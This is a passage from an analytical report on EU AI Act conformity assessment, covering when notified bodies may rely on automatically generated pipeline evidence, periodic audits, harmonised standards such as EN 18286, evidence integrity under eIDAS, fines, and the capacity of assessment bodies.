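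A notified body that wants to repeat a recorded test can see the data sets fairly early, but it gets the model's parameters only after it has exhausted other reasonable means and given its reasons. It can repeat many tests without the parameters by sending pictures to the running software and counting the errors. But to confirm that the software contains the model named in the record, somebody has to hash the model file. Hardware attestation could confirm this without showing the parameters to the notified body.

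Under point 4.6, if the notified body refuses a certificate because the training data are inadequate, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. A control that found the problem before training would save the provider that work, even if the notified body gave the control no legal weight.

Providers of AI in medical devices and other regulated products follow the product's own assessment procedure, with parts of Annex VII added. Until July 2026, the added parts mainly concerned data, tests and access to the model. The European Parliament and Council then passed a law meant to simplify the AI Act, which added point 3, on the quality management system, and point 5, which contains the periodic audits. They describe this change as a "technical correction", but it extended the Act's periodic audits to more systems and made no exception for providers with automatically generated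 evidence.

### Which replacements are lawful

The Act treats the gathering of evidence, the audit dates and the auditor's judgement differently.

| What automation would replace | Provider assesses itself | Notified body assesses under Annex VII |
|---|---|---|
| Manual gathering of evidence | Allowed | Allowed |
| Fixed audit dates | The Act sets none | The interval is open, but audits must recur |
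| Outside judgement | The Act requires none | Needs an amendment |

Annexes VI and VII don't require a person to collect the evidence by hand. However, Annex IV, the Act's list of technical documentation, requires test logs and "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". A pipeline that only saves its results to a folder doesn't meet this requirement, because a named person has to sign the reports. Because the requirement covers "all" test reports, a supervisor could argue that the documentation was incomplete if the bank ran an attack test ten times and filed only the run that passed. The bank might reply that it had written only one report, and the Act doesn't define "test reports" closely enough to rule out that argument.

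Retention periods are another practical limit. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system reaches the market. ETSI's support-ticket example sets a 180-day retention period for its evidence, which is too short for any test report that belongs in that documentation.

Annex VII requires "periodic audits" but sets no interval. A notified body could therefore visit a company with good automatic records every two years instead of every year, but it could not stop visiting. Certificates also expire after at most four years for Annex III systems and five for products, and renewing one requires a reassessment.

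Medical-device law is stricter. It requires a notified body to audit the manufacturer at least once every 12 months and to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. In December 2025 the Commission proposed keeping the audits but allowing longer intervals between them, more remote audits, and unannounced visits only where there is a reason for one. The proposal would also move medical devices to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, as the July amendment did for machinery. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products in that section, so the audit rules for medical AI would come from device law alone. The yearly audit remains mandatory until Parliament and the Council adopt the proposal.

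Replacing the notified body's judgement would conflict with more than one provision of the AI Act. The body has to examine the documentation, decide whether the system complies and give reasons. If it later finds a fault, it can suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate, but it has to take proportionality into account, and the provider must be able to appeal. The software behind ETSI's "living certificate" could alert the body to a fault, but the body would still have to consider whether withdrawing the certificate would be proportionate.

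The Commission may be able to remove some of these obstacles by itself, because Article 43 allows it to update Annexes VI and VII by delegated act in light of technical progress. It could probably use this power to rewrite point 5 so that current automatic evidence justified fewer visits. Whether it could abolish outside audits is more doubtful, because the EU treaties allow delegated acts to change only non-essential parts of a law, and a court might consider independent surveillance essential. An ordinary amendment by Parliament and the Council would be safer.

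### How a format or method gains legal weight

If every bank in Europe adopted OSCAL, their records would be easier to compare but would have no more legal force. A format or method gets legal force from an act of a body with the authority to confer it, and these acts vary widely in strength.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard, cited in the Official Journal | A European standards body drafts it and the Commission cites it | Presumption of conformity |
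| Common specification | Commission | Presumption of conformity |
| Documentation form for smaller companies | Commission | Notified bodies must accept it |
| Guidelines | Commission | Not binding, but states consider them in their rules on penalties |
| Assessment procedure | A notified body | Applies to that body's own clients |
| ETSI TS 104 008 | ETSI | None of its own |
| OSCAL | NIST | None in the EU |

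The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof, so a public authority has to disprove conformity. If a cited standard defined how to measure the accuracy of credit models, and the bank followed it, a supervisor who thought the model inaccurate would have to show why. The presumption applies only to systems that actually follow the standard. A recorded pass does not establish it, and the supervisor can still check whether the bank measured what the standard prescribes.

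The Commission requests a standard, and the standards bodies draft it with Commission staff attending as observers. After publication, the Commission checks whether the text reflects the law and, if it does, cites it in the Official Journal. Each cited standard comes with an annex that maps the legal requirements to its clauses. Anyone who writes controls could start from that map instead of inventing their own.

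For the AI Act, one standard has completed the process. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of EN 18286, a quality management standard for all kinds of AI providers, known in draft as prEN 18286. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October.

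That took 94 days. If the Commission needed as long for each of the others, CEN and CENELEC would have to adopt them by the end of August 2027 for the Commission to cite them before the duties for credit scoring begin on 2 December. Several were still some way from adoption in mid-2026. The draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went to national members for comment in May, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), on cybersecurity, was a draft in July. VDE also lists a forthcoming framework for conformity assessment, prEN 18285, which would be a natural place to state when an assessor may rely on automatic evidence.

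EN 18286 adds little support to the evidence from the credit-scoring run, because it concerns how a company organises its work. Following it creates no presumption that 79.5% is an appropriate accuracy. Even the presumption it does create is in some doubt, because the European Commission's request for the standards describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, while the duty to have a quality management system is in Article 17. But the July amendment also refers to a presumption for the part of the Act that contains Article 17, so lawmakers evidently meant the standard to create one. Banks need the standard less than most companies, because the Act treats much of their quality management duty as fulfilled if they follow the governance rules for financial institutions.

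ISO/IEC 42001, an older standard that many companies already use to manage AI, can't fill the gap because the European Commission considers its goals and definitions out of line with the Act. A company whose pipeline maps its controls to the standard may have useful evidence, but the mapping gives it no presumption of conformity.

Standards also affect who reviews the evidence. A provider of biometric systems can choose to assess itself instead of using a notified body only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. VDE notes that while these are missing, the provider needs a notified body. The standards that would give pipeline evidence more legal weight would therefore also let some providers avoid having a notified body review it.

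The form in the table is the closest the Act comes to officially recognising a format. Small companies and, since July, somewhat larger ones called small mid-caps may supply their technical documentation in a simplified form designed by the Commission, and notified bodies "shall accept the form". If the Commission published the form as a machine-readable template, every notified body would have to be able to read it, but would not have to accept its contents as true. The Commission must also publish a template for post-release monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, and could make that machine-readable too.

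The Commission must issue guidelines on how to apply Articles 8 to 15, and these could give examples of acceptable test records. A notified body can act sooner by allowing automatically generated evidence in its own procedure, as Cilla Ugarte and colleagues hope. But another notified body could reject the same file, so a provider that changed assessors might have to start again. The Act provides for a coordination group of notified bodies, which could agree on one template.

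ETSI TS 104 008 is more likely to be recognised than OSCAL because it comes from a European standards body, but neither is close to recognition. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI, for the AI Act standards, and ETSI's document is a technical specification, not yet a European standard. A cited standard could refer to ETSI's method, or the Commission could draw on it in a common specification. OSCAL would first need a European standards committee to adopt the format or refer to it.

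The committees' standards are not machine-readable either. A standards shop sells the cybersecurity draft as a PDF. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues suggest that standards bodies publish controls as code, which would change how these bodies work and perhaps how they earn money.

Whoever writes the code will also choose thresholds that affect millions of people. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman called for more openness in how EU AI standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Openness is especially relevant to executable controls. If a committee set the minimum gender ratio at 0.80, software across Europe would apply that figure automatically, and outsiders would need to know who chose it and why.

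### Conditions for relying on the file

A notified body that wanted to base part of its assessment on pipeline evidence would need the following.

| Condition | Who could meet it | What EU law already provides |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed format and metric definitions | Standards bodies and the Commission | A form for smaller companies, but no cited standard on data or accuracy |
| A method approved in advance | The notified body | Documentation must describe the testing procedures |
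| Verified integrity | The provider, with an outside timestamp or log service | A legal presumption for certain timestamps and logs |
| Access to raw evidence | The provider | Access to data sets, and to the model as a last resort |
| Own tests and unannounced visits | The notified body | Own tests, but no mention of unannounced visits in Annex VII |
| Competence to inspect the software | The notified body, checked by the national authority that designates it | A duty to employ staff who know the relevant AI and data |
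| Rules for changes | The provider proposes and the notified body approves | Review of changes that could affect compliance |
| Liability for false evidence | National authorities and the AI Office | Fines |

EU law does more to establish the integrity of evidence than the AI Act alone would suggest. Under eIDAS, the EU's regulation on electronic identification and trust services, a timestamp from a supervised "qualified" provider carries a legal presumption that the date is accurate and that the data have not changed since. A 2024 amendment added a similar presumption for the order and integrity of entries in qualified electronic ledgers. A company that registered its test runs in such a ledger would give its notified body records that courts across the EU must presume intact. The presumption covers a record only after it enters the ledger, so it would also apply to a figure that was false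 when entered.

Raw evidence is harder to access when a test involves ethnic origin, health or another special category of personal data. The AI Act allows providers to use such data to look for bias, under strict conditions. The provider must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first, and "other parties" may not access the data. If a company tests whether its face recognition makes more errors for one ethnic group, corrects the problem and deletes the data, an auditor who arrives a year later can read the recorded ratio of error rates but can't recalculate it.

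It is also unclear whether a notified body is one of the "other parties", because Annex VII gives it access to test data where relevant. The company could avoid the dispute by running the test in an attested enclave, with code the auditor had approved, before deleting the data. Age and sex are not special categories of personal data, so the controls in the credit-scoring run would not raise this problem.

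A related provision helps a bank that buys a credit model and changes it enough to become its provider. The original supplier must then describe known failures, give the bank technical access for testing, and hand over enough documentation to assess compliance. Suppliers can avoid these duties by stating clearly that customers may not turn their system into a high-risk one. The bank should check for such a statement before signing a contract, because without the supplier's records, its own pipeline evidence would leave out the model's earlier history.

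Frequent changes to an AI system could overwhelm a notified body that read every record. MatrixOne's *Conformity assessment under the AI Act*, a consultancy's guide for makers of medical devices, explains that providers must report changes that may affect compliance to the notified body before releasing them. The body then decides whether the system needs a new assessment. If the face-recognition company updated its software every week and each update might affect accuracy, the body would receive 52 reports a year.

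The company could reduce this by describing the updates and their limits in its original documentation. It might state, for example, that each new version must stay within set error rates for every group on a test the notified body controls. The body would approve this rule once and then look mainly at versions that broke it. A control that the assessor has accepted in advance has a much firmer legal footing than a limit the company chose alone.

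A provider that gives a notified body or an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information "in reply to a request" risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Records that a pipeline sends every night may not count as such a reply, which would leave false records outside this fine. A notified body could close that gap by formally requesting all the records at the start. Providers can face larger fines for breaching other duties, and notified bodies can also be fined for neglecting theirs.

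A notified body can't pass its responsibility to a software supplier. If it has another company carry out part of the assessment, it needs the provider's agreement and remains fully responsible for the work. The Act also forbids notified bodies from advising the providers they assess, so they can't suggest better checks, as FedRAMP allowed its assessors to do.

### Capacity of the notified bodies

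In its November 2025 proposal, the European Commission listed delays in designating assessment bodies among the problems that could jeopardise the Act. When lawmakers postponed the duties eight months later, one reason they gave was that national arrangements for conformity assessment were late.

The AI Act adds assessment capacity by letting bodies that already assess products such as medical devices also assess the AI in them, provided that their independence and competence have been checked under the product law. These bodies have to apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. For now, the number of bodies designated under the Act is therefore a poor measure of how many can assess medical AI. It is a better measure for biometrics, where this arrangement doesn't apply.

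The introduction to the amendment describes the temporary power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, but the duties for AI in products begin only on 2 August 2028, about six months after that period ends. The article sets a deadline for applications but no clear end to the power. A body that applied on the last day might still be waiting for its designation when manufacturers needed it most. To speed up the process, lawmakers introduced a single application for bodies that want designation under both the AI Act and a product law, where the product law provides for one.

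Each notified body's designation covers particular types of AI, identified by codes in a new annex. This makes sense because a body that understands CT scans may know little about face recognition. Pipeline evidence therefore needs to be assessed by a body designated for that type of AI, even if the evidence is machine-readable.

The notified bodies' best-known contribution to automatic checking is probably the IG-NB questionnaire on medical AI, part of which Knoblauch and Shrestha turned into measurements. The questionnaire lists what assessors want to know about a device, but it does not commit them to accepting a program's answer. The testing industry's current concerns are more basic. In *KI-MIG*, TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's large testing companies, welcomed the plan to concentrate AI market surveillance at the Bundesnetzagentur and called for a capable authority to be built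 up quickly.

For most Annex III systems, that authority matters more than the notified bodies. If it received machine-readable files from 1,000 providers and had staff to examine 50 a year in depth, each provider could expect a visit once in twenty years. Automatic comparison could help it choose the 50. But the Act doesn't require providers to send their files regularly, so the authority would have to request them, and it would need software to read whatever arrived.

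### Double work and certification by dashboard

Providers can fairly complain that they may have to pay for both a pipeline and an audit. A company that builds a pipeline and also needs a notified body will still receive periodic visits, and the auditors may ask for information the pipeline has already recorded. A medical-device maker must also satisfy device law, though the July amendment reduces some of this duplication by confirming that one quality management system can serve both laws. The Act also requires notified bodies to avoid unnecessary burdens, which a provider could cite if an auditor demanded a hand-written copy of test results that the auditor could read in the file.

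Companies would probably gain less from having fewer audits than from shorter preparation and not having to prove the same thing to two authorities. Renda and colleagues estimated that a yearly visit cost at most €9,000, so visiting every second year would save at most €4,500 a year.

The opposite complaint is that a notified body with a long waiting list, chosen and paid by the provider, would issue a certificate after only glancing at a dashboard of passed checks. The unproven allegations against Delve illustrate this danger.

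One small part of the amended Act reduces the provider's influence over its assessor. When a system under the AI Office's supervision needs an outside assessment before release, the Commission is responsible for the assessment and entrusts it to a notified body acting on its behalf. The Commission can dismiss the body at once for poor work. However, the provider still pays the body directly, which is the arrangement that the Gujarat experiment replaced, and most credit-scoring systems will never come under this rule.

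Elsewhere, the interval between audits is not fixed, which gives notified bodies some room to answer both complaints. At each visit, the auditor could repeat a random sample of the recorded tests and trace a few results back to the raw data. If the results matched, the next visit could come later. If they didn't, it could come within months. The provider would then need the auditor's findings, and not just a year of passing results, to earn fewer audits.
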